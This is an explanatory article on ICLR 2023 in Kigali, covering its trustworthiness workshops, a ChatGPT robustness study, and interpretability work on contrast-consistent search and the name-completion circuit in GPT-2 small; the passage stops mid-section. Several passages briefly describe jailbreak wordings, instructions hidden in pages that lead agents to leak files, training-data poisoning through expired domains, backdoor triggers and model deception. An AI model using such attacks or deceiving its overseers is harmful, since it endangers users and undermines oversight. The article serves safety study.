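# ICLR 2023 in Kigali: interpretability papers and safety work after ChatGPT

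## The conference in Kigali, its calendar and its trustworthiness workshops

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is an annual conference on deep learning. It is one of the three leading machine learning conferences, along with NeurIPS and ICML. Deep learning means training neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers. A training procedure adjusts these numbers until the network's outputs fit the data, and nobody can tell by looking at them what the network has learned. The "representations" in the conference's name are the internal codes a network builds for its inputs.

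The eleventh ICLR met in Kigali, the capital of Rwanda, from 1 to 5 May 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Four of its papers became standard cases in interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally. They covered finding truth inside a language model without labelled examples, the parts of a model that complete a sentence with the right name, a small network that suddenly learned arithmetic late in training, and a model trained on the board game Othello. ICLR's *The Eleventh International Conference on Learning Representations* lists safety, fairness, privacy and interpretability among the conference's topics, alongside computer vision, speech and robotics.

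### From Addis Ababa to Kigali

ICLR had planned to meet in Africa three years earlier, in Addis Ababa. Georgia Tech (2020) described the 2020 edition as the first premier AI research conference planned for the continent. The organisers cancelled the in-person meeting on 10 March because of COVID-19. ICLR (2020) told authors to record five-minute videos instead and cut the registration fee to $50 for students and $100 for everyone else. In-person tickets had cost $450 and $550 a year earlier, according to VentureBeat's *How the coronavirus may reshape AI research conferences*. Synced (2020) reported over 5,600 participants from nearly 90 countries, up from 2,700 at the 2019 meeting. Members of the group Black in AI told VentureBeat that they would ask for an Addis Ababa edition in 2021 or 2022. ICLR stayed online in both years, so Kigali was its first in-person meeting since the pandemic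 as well as the first major AI conference in Africa.

The general chair, Yan Liu, and the senior programme chair, Been Kim, wrote in *Get Ready for ICLR 2023* that the conference cost "drastically more" than before. They blamed more expensive food, travel, staff and insurance, a large fall in sponsorship, and thin reserves after years of low online fees. The Kigali Convention Centre could hold up to 2,000 people, which also limited how many could pay to attend. Talks and posters took place in person, with a livestream and a chat channel for remote participants.

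ICLR 2023 accepted 1,574 main-conference papers, 44% more than in 2022, from 4,938 submissions, an acceptance rate of about 32%, according to insideBIGDATA's *ICLR 2023 Paper Award Winners* (2023). Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2023 Venue Overview*, which draws on the reviewing site OpenReview, lists 1,575 acceptances and 4,955 submissions. Zeta Alpha's *A Guide to ICLR 2023* (2023) gives a much larger figure, "more than 2300 papers", without a breakdown. That figure probably includes workshop papers, since one paper recommended in the guide, on learning Atari games from instruction manuals, also appears in ML Anthology's *ICLRW 2023*, a list of 398 workshop papers. However, adding all 398 to the 1,574 main-conference papers gives only 1,972.

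The hosts also wanted the conference to have a lasting effect in the region. On 4 May the Rwandan IndabaX, a locally organised meeting for students, researchers and companies, ran an all-day joint programme with Black in AI. The data science platform Kaggle held a live competition on African problems with its partner Zindi. A new track, Tiny Papers, invited two-page submissions from people who might not otherwise enter the field; ICLR received 219 and chose 14 for talks and 13 for posters. One workshop was devoted to African languages, and its papers include a speech synthesiser for Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language, and a study of how well commercial language models handle African languages.

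### What the authors could have known about ChatGPT

The dates matter for reading anything from this conference. Most of those below come from the official calendar of ICLR.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 September 2022 | Deadline for main-track papers |
| 5 November 2022 | Authors receive their reviews |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 20 January 2023 | Authors receive decisions (21 January in universal time) |
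| 28 February 2023 | Deadline for Tiny Papers |
| 4 March 2023 | ICLR's date for workshops to notify their authors |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 1 May 2023 | The conference opens |
| 4–5 May 2023 | Workshops |

Authors submitted their main-track papers nine weeks before the public could use ChatGPT, so the papers cannot be responses to it, even though the audience in Kigali heard them with ChatGPT and GPT-4 in mind. Authors could revise their text after the reviews, so a mention of ChatGPT in a final version is little evidence that ChatGPT prompted the work. Preprint dates can also mislead, since authors often post a paper online months after submitting it.

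Workshops had later deadlines than the main conference and took shorter, less finished papers, so a team could start work on ChatGPT in December and still have something to submit. GPT-4 came out too late for any workshop that kept to ICLR's notification date of 4 March, but the *Call for Papers* for the workshop on robust and trustworthy machine learning (RTML) listed a notification deadline of 14 April.

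### Three workshops on trustworthiness

The workshop chairs received 51 proposals. *Announcing the Accepted Workshops at ICLR 2023*, by Walcott-Bryant, Cintas and colleagues, lists 21 in-person or hybrid workshops and 5 virtual ones. Three of the accepted workshops had "trustworthy" in their titles.

The workshop on Trustworthy and Reliable Large-Scale Machine Learning Models (RTML) met on 4 May. Its organisers were worried that large models trained on web text can produce toxic language, amplify bias against minorities, leak personal information from their training data, and fail unpredictably on unfamiliar or hostile inputs. They invited papers on topics including robustness (working reliably on such inputs), privacy, fairness, formal guarantees, explanation, and "unlearning", which means removing the influence of particular training data from a finished model. Submissions had to be unpublished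 and at most four pages long.

The organisers of the next day's workshop, Pitfalls of Limited Data and Computation for Trustworthy ML, asked how many problems with trustworthiness stem from having too little data or computing power and, according to the ICLR programme, which of them researchers might reduce by scaling up. They also counted miscalibration (a model's stated confidence not matching its accuracy), reproducibility and auditing as part of trustworthiness. More data is not always better data, however. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google Brain, gave an invited talk on an attack that involved buying expired web domains that popular image datasets still linked to. The purchases gave control over 0.01% of each dataset, and anyone training on it would have downloaded whatever the new owner put on those domains.

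The third workshop, Trustworthy Machine Learning for Healthcare, was fully virtual. Its organisers started from the observation that models did well in tests but were rarely used in clinics. The ICLR programme lists the obstacles as poor explainability, poor generalisation to new settings, unfairness and privacy.

### A workshop test of ChatGPT

The clearest example of a response to ChatGPT is *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, a paper from the RTML workshop. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested the chatbot on adversarial inputs, which are altered or written to cause mistakes, and on out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source than the training data. The adversarial inputs came from AdvGLUE, a set of standard language tasks with typos and distractions added, and ANLI, a set of inference questions that people wrote to fool earlier models. The out-of-distribution inputs were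 product reviews from the Indian shop Flipkart and medical diagnosis cases from DDXPlus, in the form of questions and patients' answers. The team gave ChatGPT no training on any of these tasks and compared it with several other models.

Some of the items look trivial. In one, ChatGPT had to judge whether "What are the best things in Hog Kong?" and "What is the best thing in Hong Kong?" mean the same thing. They do, but it answered that they do not. In another, a random user name precedes a sentence about teaching in Canada, and ChatGPT wrongly judged that the sentence answered the accompanying question.

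Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT did better than the other models on most of the classification tasks but was still "far from perfection". On the medical cases, most models performed at about chance level, while ChatGPT and the older OpenAI models did far better. The translation results were more mixed. The team translated adversarial English sentences into Chinese by hand and scored each model's version by BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how many word sequences a translation shares with the reference. ChatGPT scored 26.27 and two dedicated translation models scored 18.11 and 15.23, but text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model from the same months, scored 30.60 and also beat ChatGPT on the other two measures. The abstract's claim of "consistent advantages" in translation is therefore true against the dedicated translation models but not against text-davinci-003.

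The paper acknowledges several limits on its results. The datasets were small. Product reviews and medical questions are common on the web, so the supposedly unfamiliar inputs may not have been new to a model trained on most of it. The results also come from the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI served on 13 February 2023, which outside teams can no longer rerun. *Can we trust the evaluation on ChatGPT?* (Aiyappa, An and colleagues, 2023) argues that when a company keeps its training data secret and keeps updating the model, outsiders cannot rule out that the test questions were in the training set. For studies of ChatGPT from early 2023, this seems a more serious problem than any particular score.

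Robustness testing has since moved away from misspelt questions. Attacks on prompts, which Wang and colleagues mentioned only briefly as a further difficulty, are now a central part of the work. Testers search for wordings that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, or hide instructions in the web pages and files that an AI agent reads while doing a task. These attacks can do more harm than a wrong label on a sentence pair, because an agent that follows a stranger's instructions can leak private files.

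### What "trustworthy" left out

Alignment research starts from a different worry, that a trained model may not pursue what its developers intended and that the developers may be unable to tell. Two versions of this worry matter for the Kigali papers, latent knowledge and deception. Latent knowledge is information that a model represents internally, whether or not its output states it. Deception is when a model gives a false answer although it represents the information needed for a true one, perhaps because training rewarded answers that people liked.

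Neither appears by name in the RTML workshop's list of topics. The nearest entries are explainable methods and "futuristic concerns about trustworthy machine learning for foundation models", and the workshop's overview also mentions preparing for "unintended behaviors" of large models. A paper on deception would probably have been welcome under any of these, though deception was not the organisers' main concern.

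A fourth workshop, held virtually, came closer to alignment concerns in one respect. It dealt with backdoors, which an attacker creates by slipping altered examples into the training data so that the finished model misbehaves whenever a particular trigger appears in the input. A model with a backdoor can pass every ordinary test. The alignment worry is that ordinary training could produce similar hidden behaviour without an attacker.

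Wang and colleagues could mark ChatGPT wrong because they had the right answers for the sentence pairs they tested. Evaluators can't do this when nobody has an answer key, or when the model's answer is false in a way that the person checking it cannot see. In those cases they would like evidence from somewhere other than the output, and interpretability is one place to look for it.

### Four papers that looked inside

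The better-known interpretability papers were in the conference's main track. Collin Burns and colleagues presented contrast-consistent search, a method for using a model's internal states to tell true statements from false ones without labels. Kevin Wang and colleagues (a different Wang from the ChatGPT study) traced how the language model GPT-2 small picks the right name to end a sentence. Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small network that shows grokking, a sudden rise in accuracy on unseen data long after the network has fitted its training data. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves, represents the board.

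| Paper | First preprint | Presentation at ICLR |
|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* | December 2022 | Poster |
| Wang and colleagues, *Interpretability in the Wild* | November 2022 | Poster |
| Nanda and colleagues, *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* | January 2023 | Notable, top 25% |
| Li and colleagues, *Emergent World Representations* | October 2022 | Notable, top 5% (oral) |

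According to Paper Copilot's count, ICLR accepted 1,204 papers as ordinary posters and labelled another 280 "top 25%" and 91 "top 5%". All four papers met the September deadline, but two came out as preprints after ChatGPT's release.

None of these four papers, which later became famous, won a prize. Mengdi Wang, in *Announcing the ICLR 2023 Outstanding Paper Award Recipients*, named four outstanding papers and five honourable mentions, which a committee had picked from an initial pool of 67. The winners' topics ranged from generating 3D objects from text to antibody design. One winner, by Erik Wijmans and colleagues, was closely related to the Othello paper and studied what sort of map forms in the memory of navigation agents without sight, so the committee had nothing against research on internal representations. Follow-up work was already under way by May. The workshop papers in ML Anthology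 include another study of grokking, by William Merrill and colleagues, and one by Bilal Chughtai with two of the grokking paper's authors on how networks learn the operations of mathematical groups.

### One sentence through a transformer

All four papers study transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT, and they share a small set of terms that an example can illustrate. Suppose a language model has to predict what comes after "The capital of Rwanda is".

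Software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Say there are five here, one per word. The model looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token; in GPT-2 small each list has 768 numbers. This vector is the starting point of the *residual stream*, the running vector at each token position that every later stage reads from and adds to. Those stages are the *layers*, stacked one after another. If *x* is the vector at one position before a layer, then after a typical layer it is

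*x*′ = *x* + *a* + *m*

where *a* is the contribution of the layer's attention heads and *m* that of a second block, which works on each position separately. Because layers add and do not overwrite, information from an early layer can remain available to a late one. An *activation* is a vector of numbers that the network computes at a given layer and position while it processes an input. The network's weights stay the same from one sentence to the next, and the activations change.

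An *attention head* copies information from earlier positions to the current one. Without heads, the position of "is" would contain nothing about Rwanda. A head at "is" assigns a weight to each position up to its own, with the weights adding up to one, and copies a mixture of information from those positions in those proportions. If one head gives most of its weight to "Rwanda", information about the country reaches the end of the sentence, where the model uses it.

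After the last layer the model turns the final vector at "is" into a *logit* for every token in its vocabulary. A logit is a raw score, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Here *z*ᵢ is the logit of token *i*, and the sum runs over all tokens. The relative probabilities of tokens depend only on the differences between their logits. If the logit of "Kigali" is 2 higher than that of "Nairobi", its probability is exp(2), or about 7.4, times as high.

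To find where the model represents the country, a researcher can use a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations. The researcher runs many sentences about different countries through the model, saves the activations at "is" in some layer, and trains the probe to identify the country. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, those activations contain information about the country. The model may not use that information, though, because a probe can detect something that plays no part in the model's prediction.

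To find out what the model uses, researchers have to interfere with it. In an *ablation*, or knockout, they replace a component's output with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and check how the model's performance suffers. If the logit of "Kigali" drops when one attention head is ablated, that head probably mattered. The choice of replacement also matters, because a zero may put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, which may cause some of the damage.

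*Patching* is more selective. The researcher runs the model on a second sentence, "The capital of Kenya is", saves one activation, and inserts it at the same place while the model processes the sentence about Rwanda. If the prediction changes from "Kigali" to "Nairobi", the activation carried information about the country, and the rest of the network used it. If the prediction doesn't change, the information may pass through another part of the network, or through several at once.

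*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to build on such experiments and reverse-engineer, from weights and activations, the algorithm a trained network uses to get from input to output. A *circuit* is the subset of components that carries out one behaviour, together with the connections between them. For the sentence about Rwanda, a circuit might include the head that moves information about the country to the last position and the later components that turn "Rwanda" into "Kigali".

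## Finding what a language model knows without labels

A language model's output can differ from its latent knowledge because of how developers train it. They first train it to imitate human text, which contains many mistakes. They then often reward it for answers that people rate highly, but raters miss some errors. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) argued in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that larger models probably would not solve the problem, because it comes from what training rewards rather than a lack of ability. They proposed reading answers from the model's activations with a probe trained without labeled answers.

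### The case for doing without labels

An ordinary probe needs labelled examples. People can label "Are cats mammals?", but not questions that only a better-informed model could answer. A probe trained on human labels may also learn to predict what people believe, which matches the truth on easy questions but can differ on hard ones.

Collin Burns, the lead author, thought that unsupervised methods, which use no labels, had a better chance of working on models that know more than their supervisors. These methods don't rely on people to judge the answers, so a question beyond human knowledge is not necessarily different in kind from an easy one. Success on questions that people can check would then be some evidence that a method also works on questions they can't check.

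Burns had several reasons to expect that a search for truth without labels could succeed. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, so tracking whether a text is true should help a model predict what comes next. Networks often represent useful features as directions in activation space, which a simple probe can read. Truth is also logically consistent, since a statement and its negation cannot both be true, and Burns expected few other features in a model to have this property.

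A search for what a model knows might instead find "what a human would say", and Burns conceded that current models may represent nothing closer to truth than that. For a future model that represents both human answers and its own view, Burns suggested comparing the two features on questions beyond human knowledge. The human feature should give probabilities near 50% on those questions, while the feature for the model's own view should give probabilities near 0 or 1. This test works only if people recognise their own ignorance, because both features will give probabilities near 0 or 1 when people are confident and wrong.

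### How contrast-consistent search works

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) starts with a list of yes-no questions without answers. The researcher turns each question into a *contrast pair*, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (*x*⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (*x*⁻). Exactly one text in each pair is true. The researcher runs both texts through the model, keeping its weights fixed, and saves the activation at the last token of each, φ(*x*).

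The two activations differ in two obvious ways. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. To remove the first difference, CCS subtracts each group's mean:

φ̃(*x*⁺) = φ(*x*⁺) − μ⁺  and  φ̃(*x*⁻) = φ(*x*⁻) − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the average activation over all the "Yes" texts and μ⁻ the average over all the "No" texts. A linear probe then turns each adjusted activation into a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the text is true:

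*p*(*x*) = σ(θ·φ̃(*x*) + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*))

Training adjusts only the direction θ and the offset *b*. It minimises the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

consistency loss = [*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]²

confidence loss = min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

Suppose the probe gives the "Yes" text 0.9 and the "No" text 0.2. These add up to 1.1 instead of 1, so the consistency loss is 0.1² = 0.01. The smaller probability is 0.2, so the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, and the total is 0.05. Both losses are needed because each rules out a useless solution that the other would allow. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything has no consistency loss but a confidence loss of 0.25, while one that outputs 0 for everything has no confidence loss but a consistency loss of 1.

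To answer a question, CCS averages its two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes", *p*(*x*⁺) and 1 − *p*(*x*⁻). In the example, the average is (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85, so CCS predicts "Yes".

A probe that gives 1 to every true statement and 0 to every false one has zero loss, but so does a probe that does the opposite. Training therefore sorts the answers into two groups without settling which group is "true". Burns and colleagues scored both possible labelings against the correct answers and reported the better one. This uses a small amount of information from the labels and means the reported accuracy on a test can never fall below 50%.

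They also described a way to identify the false group using conjunctions. Joining a statement from one group to a statement from the other with "and" must produce a false statement, which in principle shows which group is false. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky et al., 2023) used conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised.

### Results on six models

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, which included film reviews, news topics, story endings and common-sense questions. They compared it with calibrated zero-shot, which means asking the model directly and shifting the threshold so that half of its answers fall on each side. They also compared it with a supervised probe, which was trained on correct labels and served as a ceiling.

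| Accuracy (%) | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |
| Mean without T0 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

The mean leaves out T0 because its training data included nine of the ten datasets. CCS beat direct questioning by four points on average, about a quarter of the gap between direct questioning and the supervised probe. Most of that gain came from T5, and the average gain across the other four models was just under two points. CCS's accuracy also varied about half as much with the wording of the prompt.

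A CCS probe trained on one dataset usually worked on others, including tasks with different answer words. Training only on Amazon reviews gave an average accuracy of 71.8% across datasets, slightly higher than training on each dataset separately. This makes it unlikely that CCS had just learned a quirk of each dataset.

For alignment, the more interesting test was whether CCS would still work when a model's output was wrong. The team put a series of wrongly answered questions before each prompt to try to make the model imitate them. This had little effect on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The result is encouraging, but a prefix with *correct* answers had a similar effect on UnifiedQA, so its accuracy may have fallen because the input was unusual and not because it was imitating wrong answers.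 CCS also held up only on activations from the model's encoder, which processes the question. On activations from its decoder, which writes the answer, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. Burns and colleagues did not test any model that was actively lying, because they knew of no existing setup for doing so.

The datasets were also balanced, with each answer correct equally often, and *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) showed that CCS can perform worse on imbalanced data. One likely reason is the subtraction step. If nearly every correct answer is "Yes", nearly every "Yes" text is true, so subtracting that group's mean removes much of the information about truth along with the information about the word. This imbalance is hard to check for without labels.

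### Why consistency does not single out knowledge

The main objection to CCS came from Google DeepMind in December 2023. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-no feature of the questions can satisfy the CCS loss perfectly. The proof is short. Let *h* be any such feature, for instance whether the question has an even number of letters, with *h* = 1 for even and *h* = 0 for odd. Now take a probe with

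*p*(*x*⁺) = *h*  and  *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h*

This probe answers "Yes" to every question with an even number of letters. Its two probabilities always add up to 1, so the consistency loss is zero, and one of them is always 0, so the confidence loss is also zero. Its loss is as low as that of a probe that answers every question correctly.

A second theorem shows that an imperfect probe can be converted into one that gives any chosen set of answers at exactly the same loss. Wherever the imperfect probe disagrees with the chosen answers, the new probe replaces both probabilities in the pair with one minus their value. This requires a small correction to the original confidence loss, which favours low probabilities. Under the original formula, 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, but the flipped values 0.1 and 0.8 give a loss of only 0.02.

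These theorems show that bad solutions exist, but not that training will find them. A linear probe can only use information that the activations encode linearly, and they may contain nothing about the number of letters. However, the proof removes the original argument for expecting CCS to find knowledge. Whether CCS finds it in practice depends on which feature is most prominent in the activations.

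Farquhar and colleagues then tested this on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the film review prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The CCS probes' accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to chance, and many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting point, identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

Both texts in a pair end in the same added word, so a probe that responded to that word alone would give them the same probability and would not have a low loss. To be consistent, the probe must give a higher probability to "positive" in the banana prompts and to "negative" in the shed prompts. The activations evidently contained a direction that combined the added word with "positive" or "negative", and subtracting the means did not remove it.

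Random nouns are an artificial distraction, so the team also tested opinions. When each prompt stated what a character called Alice thought of the review, the probes predicted Alice's opinion regardless of what the review said. In a subtler version, Alice answered example questions correctly except when they were about companies, because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer about companies but did well on other topics. Two simpler unsupervised methods still mostly gave the right answer in this version.

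Farquhar and colleagues pointed out that, on the film reviews, the probe might only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt. This is a simpler explanation than the probe having found Alice's beliefs. Under either explanation, the probe was not detecting the model's own assessment of the review.

Burns had hoped that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, which researchers could list and tell apart. Farquhar and colleagues thought this unlikely because predicting internet text requires a model to represent what many people and groups believe, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. This part of the objection seems the hardest to answer, because stricter consistency checks would not exclude a coherent set of false beliefs.

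### Many directions or one

Fabien Roger had already looked for alternative directions in real activations. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), Roger trained a CCS probe, then a second one constrained to be perpendicular to the first, and so on for 20 rounds. Accuracy fell only slightly. On UnifiedQA, the first probe scored 92% and the second scored 91%.

One of the CCS authors replied that the 20 directions might all produce the same answers. For example, if all true statements lie at the point (1, 1) and all false ones at (−1, −1), the horizontal and vertical coordinates each separate them perfectly, so two perpendicular directions carry the same information. Another of Roger's results fits this explanation. Removing a single direction, the difference between the average true and average false activation, reduced both CCS and supervised probes to chance.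 The CCS author took this as a sign that there was only one truth-like feature, though CCS had not located its direction exactly. Finding that direction required labels, so the experiment does not show how an unsupervised method could find it.

Roger's other checks were less favourable to CCS. Probes with random directions averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets, partly because each probe is scored on the more accurate of its two possible labelings. The CCS author replied that going from 75% to 95% removes four-fifths of the errors. Roger also found that the loss on new questions was sometimes above 0.2, the loss a probe would get by giving a probability of 0.4 every time. A CCS probe can therefore classify well while its supposed probabilities are badly wrong.

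Some evidence for the defenders came from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023), which tested models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Both supervised and unsupervised probes on the middle layers, fitted on examples where the model answered truthfully, generalised well to examples where it did not. This is close to the test that Burns and colleagues had lacked, and it shows that a model can represent a correct answer without giving it. But the researchers had trained the models to err on a simple cue, and a model that learned to deceive on its own might not represent the correct answer in a form that probes can read so easily.

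### What the two losses do

If consistency does not explain why CCS often works, the original results offer part of another explanation. Burns and colleagues had also applied principal component analysis, a standard way to find the direction along which data vary most, to the difference between the two activations in each contrast pair. It scored 70.1%, against 71.2% for CCS. Most of the accuracy seems to come from the contrast pairs, because they cancel out almost everything except the answer.

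In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) tested the two parts of the CCS loss separately on Llama-2-7b, a model from 2023. On five datasets where CCS did well, training with only the confidence loss gave accuracies from 81% to 100%, while training with only the consistency loss gave 60% to 70%. The consistency loss alone does worse because a probe can satisfy it without separating true statements from false ones, using a direction along which the activations hardly vary, so that every probability is close to 0.5. The confidence loss pushes the probe towards directions with more variation, which often happen to separate true from false.

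Consistency still has some value, though. When Schouten and Bloem read the activations at the full stop after the answer, principal component analysis fell to 51% on statements about cities, while CCS scored 98%. They proposed looking for directions that are consistent relative to how much the activations vary along them. This turns the search into an eigenvalue problem, which can be solved exactly and doesn't depend on a random starting point. The method was about as accurate as CCS, and its eigenvalues can show when a dataset fails to isolate a single feature. That would be a useful warning for someone without labels, though it would not reveal whether a cleanly isolated feature is truth or Alice's opinion.

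*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, by Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, applies CCS more directly to safety. It uses a variant of the method on harmful and safe statements to measure whether a model's internal representations stay consistent when the statements are reversed.

### From probes to coherent labels

The largest improvement in accuracy came from internal coherence maximization (ICM), a method without a probe that Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. The team, which included Burns and Roger, accepted the criticism that many prominent features besides knowledge can satisfy logical consistency.

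ICM gives every example in a dataset a label such as "True" or "False" and searches for the set of labels with the highest score:

score = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

To measure mutual predictability, the researchers show the model all the labelled examples except one and record the log probability it gives to the missing label. They repeat this for every example and add up the results. The score combines this total, weighted by a number α, with a penalty for contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same arithmetic problem "True". Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so the search starts with about eight random labels and adds or changes one at a time. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, which helps it escape a poor start. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the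 finished labels.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Fine-tuning on outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Judging answers that may repeat common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (labels from human annotators) |

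The CCS figures use the best layer and the better of the two labelings. The methods are still not quite comparable, because ICM retrains the model and CCS only fits a small probe to it. The models were versions of Llama 3. Wen and colleagues wrote that they at first thought the results were too good to be true. They repeated the runs using files without labels, and one co-author reproduced the findings with separate code on another model.

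The researchers also tested ICM on a task where models outperform people, guessing which of two blog posts a man had written. ICM reached about 80% accuracy, the same as training on correct labels, while human annotators reached 60%. In a larger trial, they used ICM's labels to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. According to an automated judge, this assistant on average matched one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code.

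These results support Burns's view that unsupervised methods can work where human supervision is weak. But ICM drops one of CCS's original restrictions by relying on the model's own predictions of which labels belong together. CCS avoided using the model's outputs because a model trained on human text may repeat human errors.

ICM also depends on the model already having the right concept. Wen and colleagues made up a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods can work. It treats a pretrained model as a prior, a starting estimate of which patterns of behaviour are likely, and shows that the most coherent behaviour is also the simplest to describe under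 that prior. Such a prior should help where the training text favours the right answer, but the most coherent labels could be wrong where the text repeats a shared mistake. The high score on TruthfulQA is some reassurance, but people have already corrected the misconceptions it tests in writing, so the model could have learned the corrections in training.

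## The circuit that completes a sentence with the right name

Contrast-consistent search reads information from a model's activations, but it doesn't show how the model uses that information. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain one behaviour of a language model from input to output. They chose GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. It is tiny by current standards but was larger than the models in most earlier work of this kind.

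The behaviour is *indirect object identification* (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The team generated sentences like this from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. On 100,000 of them, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time. The mean difference in logits was 3.56, which would make "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

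A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argued that a circuit of attention heads in GPT-2 small does roughly this.

### Path patching and mean ablation

Ordinary patching changes a head's output for everything downstream, so the change can reach the prediction directly or through other heads. *Path patching*, which the team introduced, isolates the direct effect. It needs a second sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to", which has no single right answer. To measure a head's direct effect on the logits, the researchers:

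1. run both sentences and save the output of every head;
2. run the Mary sentence again with this one head's output taken from the Gary sentence and all other heads held at their original outputs, and record the final residual stream;
3. run the Mary sentence a last time, insert the recorded value at the end, and measure how much the logit difference changes.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 stops the effect from travelling through them. The researchers could also record the input to another head instead of the final residual stream, which let them work backwards from the output, checking at each stage which earlier heads mattered.

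To knock out a head, the team replaced its output with its average over sentences from the same template that had three different names. This mean ablation removes information about which names appear but keeps what all the sentences share, such as their grammar. An average over ordinary IOI sentences would also keep the information that one name is repeated. The team used that average in an early version of the work, and knocking out the heads that detect repetition seemed to have little effect.

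### From the second "John" to "Mary"

The circuit starts at the second "John". *Duplicate-token heads* there attend to the first "John" and pass on its position. *Induction heads* do a similar job with help from an earlier head, which copies to "went" the information that the previous word was "John". The induction heads at the second "John" then attend to "went" because it followed an earlier "John".

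*S-inhibition heads* (S stands for the subject, John) then carry this information from the second "John" to the final word, "to". A head's attention to an earlier position depends on how well a *query* vector from the head's current position matches a *key* vector from the earlier one. The S-inhibition heads change the queries of the *name-mover heads* so that these attend less to "John". The name movers therefore attend mostly to "Mary" (average attention weight 0.59) and copy that name to the output.

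| Type of head | Number | Where it acts | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | Copies information about the first "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | second "John" | Signals that the name is repeated |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | Signals the same by way of "went" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | "to" | Turns attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | "to" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
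| Negative name mover | 2 | "to" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | "to" | Takes over if the name movers fail |

These add up to 26 heads, the number in the preprint. The abstract on ICLR's page for *Interpretability in the Wild* gives 28.

The S-inhibition heads could be signalling "avoid the name John" or "avoid the name in that position". To separate the two, the team patched in these heads' outputs from altered sentences, in which the names had changed, swapped places, or both. The results roughly fit a simple sum:

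logit difference ≈ 2.31 *P* + 0.99 *T*

*P* is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one. *T* is 1 for the original name signal, −1 for a reversed one, and 0 for a signal about an unrelated name. Position matters more than the name itself. When the team reversed both signals, the measured difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

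The negative name movers are harder to explain, since they make the correct name less likely. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads hedge the model's predictions, because training heavily penalises confident mistakes.

### The backup heads

Most surprisingly, when the team knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads began to do the copying. The team identified eight of these heads as *backup name movers*. Only four closely resembled the originals, and one normally copied the first "John".

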